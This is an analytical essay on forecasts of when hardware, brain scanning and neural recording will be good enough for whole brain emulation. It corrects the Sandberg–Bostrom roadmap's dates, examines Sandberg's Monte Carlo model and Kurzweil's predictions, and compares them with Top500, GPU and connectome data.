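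The supercomputer column uses a decade time of 3.7 years, taken from the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines between 1993 and 2008. It gives 2019 for spiking neurons and 2033 for electrophysiology. Supercomputers improved faster partly because builders kept adding processors, so some of the growth came from bigger machines rather than cheaper computing. The Top500 data contain no prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom used the price of a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which had just reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS and cost about $100 million.

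Memory per dollar has its own trend, growing tenfold every 4.8 years, and the roadmap predicted that $1 million would buy enough for a spiking model by 2019. An emulation needs both memory and processing, so its date is the later of the two. On the commodity trend, enough processing for the spiking model would become affordable 23 years after the memory.

### The price behind the faster column

The supercomputer dates do not match their column's $1 million label, a problem Sandberg and Bostrom do not mention. Recalculating them shows that they all follow from a starting point of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008, the speed of the whole Roadrunner supercomputer. For spiking neurons, the shortfall is a factor of 1,000, or three decade times, which gives 2019. But $1 million would have paid for only a hundredth of Roadrunner.

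The roadmap's appendix gives a price formula that allows for this. It starts at 10.26 million FLOPS per dollar in 2008, so $1 million buys about 10¹³ FLOPS. The shortfall is therefore 100 times larger, and closing it takes two more tenfold improvements, which makes every date 7.4 years later. The hardware for emulation at the level of spiking neurons becomes affordable in 2026, and at the level of electrophysiology in 2041.

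Two other figures in the roadmap show that the label is wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom say a $1 billion project could subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. For spiking neurons, that gives 2008, the year they published the roadmap. But at Roadrunner's price, $1 billion would have bought about 10¹⁶ FLOPS in 2008, a hundredth of the 10¹⁸ that the model needs. The appendix also extrapolates the speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer, which costs around $10 million. The roadmap gives the formula's unit as FLOPS, but it must be millions of FLOPS. With that correction, the machine would reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2027, eight years after a $1 million machine was supposed to reach that speed.

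The simplest correction is to read the column as dates for a project with $100 million. The table shows both versions. It also shows the dates for the computing requirements after correcting the roadmap's multiplication errors, which are 10¹⁹ FLOPS for spiking neurons and 10²¹ FLOPS for electrophysiology.

| Model | FLOPS | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, $100 million | Supercomputer, $1 million |
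|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons, as printed | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Spiking neurons, corrected | 10¹⁹ | 2049 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Electrophysiology, as printed | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Electrophysiology, corrected | 10²¹ | 2061 | 2030 | 2037 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the brain at the level of electrophysiology is enough. The supercomputer trend supports this with either budget, but the commodity trend does not.

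### How far an error moves the date

A tenfold error in the computing required moves the date by the time the trend takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and 6.4 on the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from this that exact numbers were unnecessary, which is fair for a single factor of ten. But the levels of detail favoured by the experts at their workshop range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, a difference of 26 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower. Going from a model of average activity in groups of neurons, at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, to one that tracks the states of protein complexes, at 10²⁷, delays the date by 44 years on the faster trend and 77 on the slower.

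A larger budget brings the date forward. Raising it a thousandfold, from $1 million to $1 billion, gains 11 or 19 years. Running the emulation at a thousandth of normal speed would gain the same number of years, at least for processing. Emulating a mouse instead of a person would also gain about as much, because a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses. A monkey such as a macaque has 14% as many, so emulating one would gain only three to five years.

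The starting price is uncertain because machines on sale at the same time differ widely in price per unit of computing power. In 2007 a small cluster called Microwulf cost $48 per billion FLOPS, while a Sun mainframe cost more than ten times as much. Sandberg and Bostrom mention in a footnote that some people put consumer graphics chips at about 20 cents per billion, around 2,000 times cheaper than their commodity formula assumes. If emulation software ran equally well on such chips, all the commodity dates would be 21 years earlier, and the date for spiking neurons would move from 2042 to 2021.

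An error in the decade time shifts the date more than the other errors do because the formula multiplies the decade time by the logarithm of the shortfall. A one-year error moves the date for spiking neurons on the commodity trend by 5.6 years and the date for electrophysiology by 9.6. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted twenty-year stretches of the price record separately and found decade times for instructions per dollar from 3.5 to 8.7 years. With these decade times and the same adjustment for floating-point arithmetic, the date for spiking neurons could fall anywhere from 2029 to 2062, and the date for electrophysiology from 2045 to 2102.

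They also had a direct measurement of floating-point speed per dollar from the Linpack benchmark. It showed a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, which would have moved the two commodity dates to 2050 and 2081. They preferred the indirect estimate, which made the first date eight years earlier and the second thirteen years earlier, because the Linpack data were noisier.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

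A single date conveys little when so many inputs are uncertain. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the fixed inputs with ranges. His Monte Carlo model repeats the calculation 100,000 times, drawing the inputs at random each time, and produces a spread of dates. Each run has six steps.

1. The program draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a typical spread of one level either way, and looks up the computing required in the roadmap.
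2. It draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. It makes a scenario for computing power per dollar by fitting an S-curve to a random sample of the historical data. The sample is as large as the original dataset but can include the same point more than once, so each run gets a slightly different curve. The year in which the budget buys enough computing is the hardware date.
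4. It picks a year within the next thirty for serious work on scanning to begin, and adds a delay that averages about ten years before someone can scan a human brain.
5. It adds a separate and much more variable delay for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of thirty years, before researchers can turn the scan into a working model.
6. The emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates.

Among the successful runs, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter succeeded by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, but only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

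The simple formula gives a similar hardware date for typical inputs. The middle of Sandberg's budget range, on a logarithmic scale, is about $32 million. With that budget and the roadmap's printed figure for electrophysiology, the commodity trend gives 2058.

The median of 2064 excludes the 20% of runs in which computing levelled off before it was good enough. If those runs count as failures, the median moves to the date by which 62.5% of the successful runs have succeeded, some time between 2064 and 2080. People who quote the 2064 date tend to omit that it covers only the successful runs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a probability of about 50% for emulation by 2064 and credits it to the 2008 roadmap, which contains no such estimate.

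Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses and told readers to take its predictions "with a great deal of salt". The delays for scanning and neuroscience are not based on any measured trend. The model also assumes that researchers can work out how to interpret the scan, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that they cannot. It leaves out the cost of energy, although in some scenarios a single emulation would use more electricity than the whole world produced in 2010.

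The middle 90% of the hardware scenarios for 2100 run from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar, a spread of 37 powers of ten. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Even if an instruction handled only one bit, a dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit to reach the top of his range. The S-curves allow this because the early part of a trend does so little to constrain its ceiling.

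### Why a curve with a limit gives an earlier date

Sandberg repeated the exercise with a different dataset and then with a different kind of curve.

| Hardware trend | Median date | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none |

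The exponential gives the latest date, even though it has no ceiling, because its growth rate is the same throughout and the slow early decades of computing lower that rate. An S-curve can start slowly, rise steeply through the recent data and flatten later, so it can follow the faster progress after 2000. In most runs it reaches the required level while it is still steep. The exponential takes about fifty years longer to reach that level.

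Fitting an exponential to only the recent data can give an earlier date. Sandberg warned that this gives the forecaster too much freedom, because they can start the "recent" period wherever it produces the growth rate they prefer. The objection is a good one, and it also applies, less strongly, to the S-curve, whose steep middle section depends heavily on the same few years.

Nordhaus's data give an earlier median because the median leaves out runs that never succeed, and most of those would have succeeded late. The S-curves fitted to his figures level off much lower, so 51% of runs never get enough computing, and there is no year by which half of all runs succeed. The runs that fail are mostly those that needed the most detail or had the slowest hardware. Suppose ten runs would succeed at ten-year intervals from 2040 to 2130. Their median date is 2085. If computing stops improving in time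 to rule out the last five, the median of the rest is 2060, although none of them succeeds any sooner.

The same selection makes hardware look less important than it was. Hardware arrived last in 56% of successful runs with the main dataset and in only 32% with Nordhaus's. But it also caused every failure, so it was the obstacle in about two thirds of all runs with either dataset.

Neuroscientists who estimated the date directly gave a later one. In a survey reported in *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, a 50% chance by 2125 and a 90% chance by 2200. The 2125 figure is coarse because the survey's options jumped from 2095 to 2125. It is close to the date from the exponential fit but doesn't support that fit, because the respondents were judging the whole achievement, not just the price of computing.

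### Surplus hardware

If hardware is ready first, it may keep improving while researchers finish the scan and the model, and the first emulation will then be cheap to copy. Sandberg measured this "overshoot" as the number of emulations that $1 million could run in real time when the first one became possible. He chose $1 million because he thought an emulation at about that price would begin to compete with human workers.

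When hardware is the last thing to arrive, the project has just enough computing for one emulation. With a budget of $1 million the overshoot is 1, and with $1 billion it is 0.001. If scanning or neuroscience arrives w years after the hardware, the overshoot becomes

(10⁶/B) × 10^(w/D).

Over twenty years, computing power grows about 1,300-fold if it increases tenfold every 6.4 years, and about 250,000-fold if it increases tenfold every 3.7 years.

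The most typical of Sandberg's runs had an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶. The extreme values came from runs in which the brain was simple to model and the breakthrough came late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. They also depend on the hardware scenarios with the highest ceilings, some of which are physically impossible, so they deserve little weight. A thousandfold overshoot needs only a couple of decades of ordinary hardware progress.

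AI forecasters call this situation a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) discusses an argument made by several AI researchers, including Moravec. These researchers argue that processing power beyond the brain's will be cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two more decades, and that such AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

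Critics mostly attack the second step, since having fast hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software. Sandberg accepts much of this criticism in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the paper. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and about twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that some research must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten years.

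Shulman and Sandberg argued that if the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. There will be little spare hardware for copies, and their number will grow only as fast as the supply of computing. If the software is hard to develop, the AI will appear later, when computing is much cheaper, and its owners will be able to run a great many copies at once. They concluded that it is difficult to argue consistently for an arrival that is both late and gradual. Sandberg added that emulation could also arrive late and in many copies at once if neuroscience delays it.

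This conclusion holds only if hardware keeps improving during the wait. If computing per dollar levels off soon after it becomes good enough for one emulation, a fifty-year delay adds almost nothing to the surplus, and a late arrival could be gradual. People could still build more computers at a constant price, but each extra emulation would cost as much as the first. Sandberg's later model allows for this because its S-curves have ceilings.

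A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how many emulations existing hardware could run. It is an informal source, and its author wrote the detailed appendices mostly with an AI model. It estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure, and that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At the central figure, all of those chips could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20.

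The central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation looks too low given the post's own memory estimate. According to the post, an emulation's synapses take up 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Twenty thousand chips hold 1.6 petabytes, so they would be enough only if roughly half to two thirds of that data could be left out. At 37,500 to 62,500 chips per emulation, 40 million chips could run roughly 640 to 1,070 emulations.

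By Sandberg's measure, there would be no surplus. At the 2023 price of $30,000 per H100, even 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, so $1 million would buy one six-hundredth of the chips for an emulation.

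## How have the earlier hardware dates turned out?

Most of the hardware dates that have passed were too early. In 2023, $1,000 bought between a fiftieth and a four-hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had forecast, depending on numerical precision. Sandberg and Bostrom's cautious price trend has been close to right for supercomputers, while their faster trend is now about 250 times too high. Nobody has emulated a brain, although AI companies have built clusters with more raw speed than a spiking model of the brain needs.

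### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. That year, the cheapest way to buy fast arithmetic was a graphics card for computer games. Nvidia launched its RTX 4090 in late 2022 at $1,599 and replaced it in 2025 with the RTX 5090, at $1,999. The table divides the peak speeds in Nvidia's specifications by price, using these list prices for the two graphics cards and $30,000 for the H100.

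| Operations per second for $1,000 | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| H100 (2023 price) | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The RTX 4090 falls short of the forecast by a factor of nearly 400 at 32 bits and about 50 at 8 bits. Updating one connection in a neural network takes a multiplication followed by an addition, which chip makers count as two operations. If Kurzweil counted each update as one "calculation", the shortfalls are twice as large.

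These prices cover only the card. The processor, memory, power supply and case might cost as much again, which would halve the figures. But Kurzweil priced his machines in constant dollars, and American prices rose by about three quarters between 2000 and 2023, so adjusting for inflation would nearly cancel the halving.

Kurzweil's assumption that neural-network calculations could be done with a saving of at least a hundredfold, particularly on analogue circuits under digital control, makes a bigger difference. With that saving, 2 × 10¹⁶ neural-network calculations should cost no more than 2 × 10¹⁴ ordinary ones. At 32 bits, $1,000 of RTX 4090 supplies about a quarter of those ordinary calculations, so by this measure the forecast missed by a factor of about four.

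The 8-bit column shows a larger miss because hardware has not achieved the full hundredfold saving. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic makes the RTX 4090 eight times as fast and the H100 thirty times. Multiplying the 8-bit speed by 100 as well would count the same saving twice, since 8-bit circuits are today's version of the simpler calculations Kurzweil had in mind, and would give 4 × 10¹⁶, twice his forecast. A fair estimate is that the forecast missed by a factor of 4 to 50, or 4 to 12 years at the rate graphics cards have been improving.

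The gap has widened since. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 should buy about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second by late 2026, ten times as many as in 2023. Per dollar of list price, the RTX 5090 is no faster than the RTX 4090 at any precision in the table, so the 8-bit shortfall has grown to a factor of about 500. The RTX 5090 also supports 4-bit numbers, and using them halves the shortfall. AI chips have improved more, but from a lower base. If the GB300 gives 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, $1,000 of it supplies the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, still less than the same money buys in a gaming card. AI companies buy these chips because the chips have far more memory and much faster links.

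Kurzweil did better with supercomputers. In the same essay he cited IBM's plan for a Blue Gene machine to reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, and predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) list Roadrunner as the first machine past 10¹⁵, with the fastest Blue Gene at just under half that speed. China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶, his estimate for the brain, in 2013. Both milestones were three years late on ordinary arithmetic, though the second was early with the allowance for neural networks. Supercomputer builders can make up for slow progress in chips by buying more of them, but someone with $1,000 cannot.

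### The roadmap's two trends

Only one date in Sandberg and Bostrom's cautious column has passed. They estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would cost $1 million in 2023, and buyers of large machines were paying less than that by 2022.

Their supercomputer column gave 2019 as the date for 10¹⁸ FLOPS, nominally for $1 million. In November of that year the fastest machine on the Top500 list, Summit, ran at 1.5 × 10¹⁷, and CDRinfo (2019) gives 1.65 × 10¹⁸ for all 500 machines together. For the $1 million label to be right, that sum would have had to buy 60% of the list's combined computing power. The forecast was also wrong if the column is read as dates for a $100 million machine, as its starting point implies, since even Summit fell short by a factor of more than six.

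The roadmap also gives formulas for computing speed per dollar, so they can be compared with what governments paid. For 2026 the cautious one works out as

2.33 × 10⁶ × 10^(0.88 × 19/5.6) = 2.3 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar,

and the supercomputer one as

10.26 × 10⁶ × 10^(18/3.7) = 7.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS per dollar.

Multiplying these by a million gives 2.3 × 10¹⁵ and 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS for $1 million. Ferguson's *No Surprise* (2008) put Roadrunner's price at $100 million. The US Department of Energy valued the contracts for Frontier (Oak Ridge) and El Capitan (Livermore) at about $600 million each. The table uses these prices and the machines' measured speeds on Linpack, the 64-bit test that decides the ranking.

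| FLOPS for $1 million, complete machine | Actual | Cautious formula | Supercomputer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Roadrunner | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| 2022, Frontier | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2024, El Capitan | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2026, El Capitan at its original price | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Speed per dollar has grown at about the rate predicted by the cautious formula. It took an average of 6.2 years to grow tenfold between Roadrunner and Frontier, and 6.7 years between Roadrunner and El Capitan. Tenfold growth takes 6.4 years under the cautious formula and 3.7 under the supercomputer formula. Converting the later prices to 2007 dollars, as the roadmap does, would raise the later machines' speed per dollar by 40 to 50%, which is not enough to change the conclusion.

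This was partly luck. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the cautious formula to ordinary processors, whose performance per dollar almost stopped improving after 2015. Frontier and El Capitan matched the formula's projection because they get most of their speed from graphics processors and similar accelerators, which the roadmap mentions only as a possibility.

Lower precision moves the result towards the faster trend. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS on a test that does much of its work at lower precision, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶ per $1 million. Spent on GPUs alone, $1 million buys 33 H100s, with 6.6 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, or 500 RTX 5090 gaming cards, with 4.2 × 10¹⁷. Only the gaming cards at 4 bits, with 8.4 × 10¹⁷, exceed the supercomputer formula's figure, and the $1 million would not cover the computers needed to run them.

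The choice of numerical precision can now change a computer's stated speed more than a decade of progress does. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a machine that AMD developed with the Department of Energy, at 3.17 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS at 64 bits, 2 × 10¹⁹ at 8 bits and 4 × 10¹⁹ at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is 126 times the 64-bit figure.

An emulation could probably use some short numbers, and the roadmap stores each of a synapse's state variables in a single byte. Updating those variables is harder because an 8-bit number has only 256 levels. If a voltage should change by a thousandth of its range in one time step, it would round back to its old value and might never change. Builders would need longer numbers for at least some of the arithmetic, so the 4-bit figures are of little use for predicting when an emulation will be possible.

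The roadmap also forecast that by 2019, $1 million would buy the eight petabytes of memory needed for a spiking model. Ordinary memory cost about $3 a gigabyte late that year, so eight petabytes would have cost roughly $24 million.

### The Top500 since 2008

In June 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass 10¹⁸ FLOPS, scoring 1.1 × 10¹⁸. The Next Platform had complained the previous November that the list still had no such machine. A Chinese machine may have reached that speed earlier, since insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) says that China had several machines of that class and had stopped submitting them. By June 2026 the public could verify five, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026).

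If supercomputers had improved from Roadrunner's speed at the rate of the roadmap's trend, they would have reached 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2019. Frontier reached that speed in 2022, three years late, and cost six times as much as Roadrunner. The delay has grown since then. The trend predicts 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS by 2026, but the fastest machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.2 × 10¹⁸, 1/34 of the predicted speed.

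The slowdown began soon after the roadmap appeared. TOP500 (2014) reported that the speed of the 500th machine had grown by 90% a year between 1994 and 2008 and by 55% a year since. The table adds figures from later lists, the last from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

| Growth per year | Fastest machine | All 500 together | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
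| June 2008 – November 2014 | 72% | 67% | 56% |
| November 2014 – November 2019 | 34% | 40% | 49% |
| November 2019 – November 2026 | 47% | 42% | 14% |

Growth in speed has slowed most at the bottom of the list. The roadmap's appendix has a formula for the speed of the 500th machine, which it treats as a machine that a brain emulation project could count on having. The formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS for 2026, but the 500th machine in November ran at 2.9 × 10¹⁵, about 120 times slower. A machine as fast as the formula predicted would have ranked twelfth.

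Two accounts of the slowdown seem to contradict each other. Feldman wrote in *TOP500 Meanderings* (2017) that the total performance of the TOP500 list had grown more slowly than Moore's law since about 2013. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) also finds a break in 2013, but says that growth since then fits Moore's law exactly. Much of the disagreement may come from using different doubling times for Moore's law. Total performance has grown by 40 to 42% a year since 2014, which matches a doubling every two years but is much slower than a doubling every 18 months.

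Feldman blamed slower progress in chips and the cost of electricity. In 2008 the ten fastest machines used 1.32 megawatts on average. Nine of the top ten in June 2026 report their power consumption. They use 22.8 megawatts on average, 17 times as much, and are about 3,300 times as fast as the top ten of 2008. Efficiency therefore improved about 190-fold, and the rest of the gain came from using more power. A computing centre that has reached the limit of its power supply must put up a new building or wait for better chips. Feldman also found that the average machine stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008.

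The TOP500 list has recently become a poorer guide to how much computing the world has. Only 27 new machines joined it in November 2026, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 attributes this to AI companies buying up the components, and sees no slowing in the technology. That explanation is plausible for the top of the list, which did not change, but less convincing for the bottom, where the speed needed to qualify rose by 7% in those six months, the same slow pace as in the previous seven years.

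### The trouble with a fast recent stretch

The commodity data gave a better forecast than the supercomputer trend, although the supercomputer trend looked like the better evidence in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom described supercomputer growth from 1993 to 2006 as very regular and good enough for reliable short-term predictions, and they thought Roadrunner's price might mean that the largest machines were improving even faster. The commodity data were noisier and included a slow period in the 1970s and 1980s that a forecaster might have been tempted to leave out.

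A close fit shows only that whatever drove the growth was steady during those years. In this case, chip speed, the number of chips per machine, and budgets for buying and powering them were all rising together. Sandberg and Bostrom saw this weakness and warned that adding processors at that rate might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space, but their table of dates doesn't account for those limits. Kurzweil's starting point, the yearly doubling of the 1990s, had the same weakness.

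Forecasters could easily repeat the mistake today with the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total is growing faster than the Top500 has over any long period, but mostly because buyers are spending more.

### Enough hardware, no emulation

The hardware already exists, despite the late dates for a $1,000 or $1 million machine. ITPro cites Epoch AI's count of a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents at the two largest AI sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. At the H100's 16-bit speed, their total peak is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is 200 times the corrected figure for spiking neurons and twice the one for electrophysiology.

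The gap between peak and real speed is part of the answer. The Top500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test in which the computer spends most of its time waiting for data, as it often would when running a brain model. LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack score.

But a slow computer would not have prevented brain emulation. A machine a thousand times too slow for real time can still run a second of brain activity in about 17 minutes. In 2008, Roadrunner was within a factor of 10,000 of the corrected spiking figure, which works out to at most about three hours per second of activity. Neuroscientists would have welcomed an emulation that slow, but they had none to run.

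Nobody has emulated the brain of a honeybee or a mouse, though existing computers can do the estimated arithmetic for both. A honeybee has about 950,000 neurons. If each had as many connections as a human neuron, a spiking model of the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which two RTX 4090s can supply at 32-bit precision. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a person, so Frontier has been able to do the arithmetic for a hundred mouse brains since 2022.

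These projects lack the information a model needs about which neurons connect, how strongly, and how each cell responds to its inputs. Izhikevich had to wire his brain-sized network of 2005 at random, so a computer four million times faster could have run it in real time but would still have simulated random wiring. Kurzweil acknowledged that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected researchers to get the rest by scanning brains, with methods that he thought would also improve exponentially.

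## Do brain scanning and neuroscience follow a trend like Moore's law?

Brain scanning has improved roughly exponentially, but mostly more slowly than computing, and the trends are based on much less data. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five to seven years with electrodes and about every two years with microscopes. Too few complete wiring maps exist to reliably estimate how fast mapping is improving. Researchers have no comparable measure of how well they can turn a map into a working model, and they have not yet done this for a worm whose wiring they mapped forty years ago.

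### Kurzweil's comparison with the genome

When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that reading the genome at the speeds then possible would take thousands of years. Kurzweil pointed out in 2001 that the fifteen-year project had nevertheless finished slightly early, and he expected brain scanning to speed up in the same way. He argued that the basic scanning techniques already existed and only had to become faster, cheaper and smaller.

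Researchers could already slice a frozen brain and image each layer, but Kurzweil thought scanning a brain from inside would be more practical. Billions of "nanobots", robots no bigger than blood cells, would travel through the capillaries and transmit their findings wirelessly. He expected nanobots by about 2030, because small devices were shrinking 5.6-fold per decade in each dimension. At that rate, a device that was one millimetre across in 2001 could be built at about the size of a red blood cell by 2030. He also expected complete maps of the neurons and synapses in a human brain by the third decade of the century.

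That decade is more than half over, and nobody has built such a robot. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Kurzweil also underestimated the detail required. He said a planned scan of a mouse at 200 nanometres was very close to the resolution needed, but researchers now use images with pixels of 10 to 15 nanometres to follow the thinnest branches of neurons. Going from 200 nanometres to 10 in all three dimensions multiplies the data by 8,000.

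Genome sequencing did not improve at a steady rate. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the laboratories it funded.

| Period | Cost at start and end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | $95 million to $7 million | 1.6 years |
| 2007–2011 | $7 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| 2011–2022 | $7,700 to about $500 | 2.7 years |

The cost of sequencing DNA fell sharply after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at once. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology might advance even faster than computer speeds. Extending the trend from 2007 to 2011 would have predicted a one-cent genome by about 2020. The fall in costs supports Kurzweil's view that a new technique can transform a field, but a trend fitted before 2007 would not have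 predicted when costs would fall or by how much.

Sequencing was also an easier problem than brain scanning. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, so a laboratory can copy it, break it up, read the pieces in any order and reread them to correct mistakes. But each brain is unique, and slicing destroys it. A neuron's branches pass through thousands of slices, so losing track of a branch in a single slice can disconnect part of the cell or join it to the wrong cell in the reconstruction.

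The amounts of data are hardly comparable either. Kurzweil put the genome at about a billion bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would take up an exabyte, a billion times as much, though their web summary gives half an exabyte. The lower figure is about right for one byte per pixel and the higher one for two.

### Recording living neurons

Researchers need recordings from living brains to estimate what a wiring map leaves out, such as how each cell responds to its inputs. They need further recordings to check whether the finished model behaves like the original brain.

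In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and plotted how many neurons each had recorded at once, mostly with electrodes that pick up the cells' electrical pulses. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within fifteen years. Musacchio (2026) reports in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that this has largely come true. Researchers now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with thousands of recording sites.

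Later analyses found faster growth. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted both a steady exponential and a double exponential, the type of curve Kurzweil used for computing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) added newer studies and used only recordings made after 1990.

| Analysis | Electrodes: doubling time | Imaging: doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | – |
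| Stevenson's later estimates | 4.5 to 6 years | – |
| xcorr, steady exponential | 4.5 years | just under 2 years |
| xcorr, double exponential | 3.6 years by 2021 | – |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 5.2 years | 1.6 years |

The double exponential fit the electrode data better than a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so the acceleration Kurzweil describes may have occurred. But the result depends heavily on the statistical method. xcorr's method gives the largest recordings more weight, which shortens the doubling time when the most recent points lie above the line. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years.

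Recent growth also depends on very few devices. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* used the same kind of Neuropixels probe. One successful invention would bend the curve upward much as lasting acceleration would, and it is not yet possible to distinguish the two from the data.

Imaging has advanced faster. Researchers engineer an animal's neurons to produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film the brain through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way. But *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. The glow rises and fades slowly, and the microscope usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, so imaging misses many spikes that an electrode would detect.

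A fairer measure multiplies the number of neurons by the number of useful samples per second. By this measure, Zanichelli and colleagues find roughly a hundredfold improvement since 2008, a doubling about every two and a half years. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, while a microscope today can sample a million cells 20 times a second. He calls this a 1,000-fold gain, but by his figures it is 20,000-fold. Over forty years, that is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the rate since 2008.

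Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse 200 times a second would require another 700-fold increase, which would take about 26 years at the same rate. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) gave a range of two decades to a century in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that it may not happen until late this century, if at all.

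The longer estimates are more believable because brain tissue itself makes recording difficult. It scatters light, which limits microscopes to imaging near the surface, and every electrode displaces some of the cells it is meant to record. The best recordings so far cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, which is small and transparent, but under 2% of those in a mouse.

### Mapping the wiring

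To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

| Map | Published | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), whole nervous system | 1986 | 300 | complete |
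| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | complete |
| Adult fruit fly, female brain | 2024 | 140,000 | complete |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |
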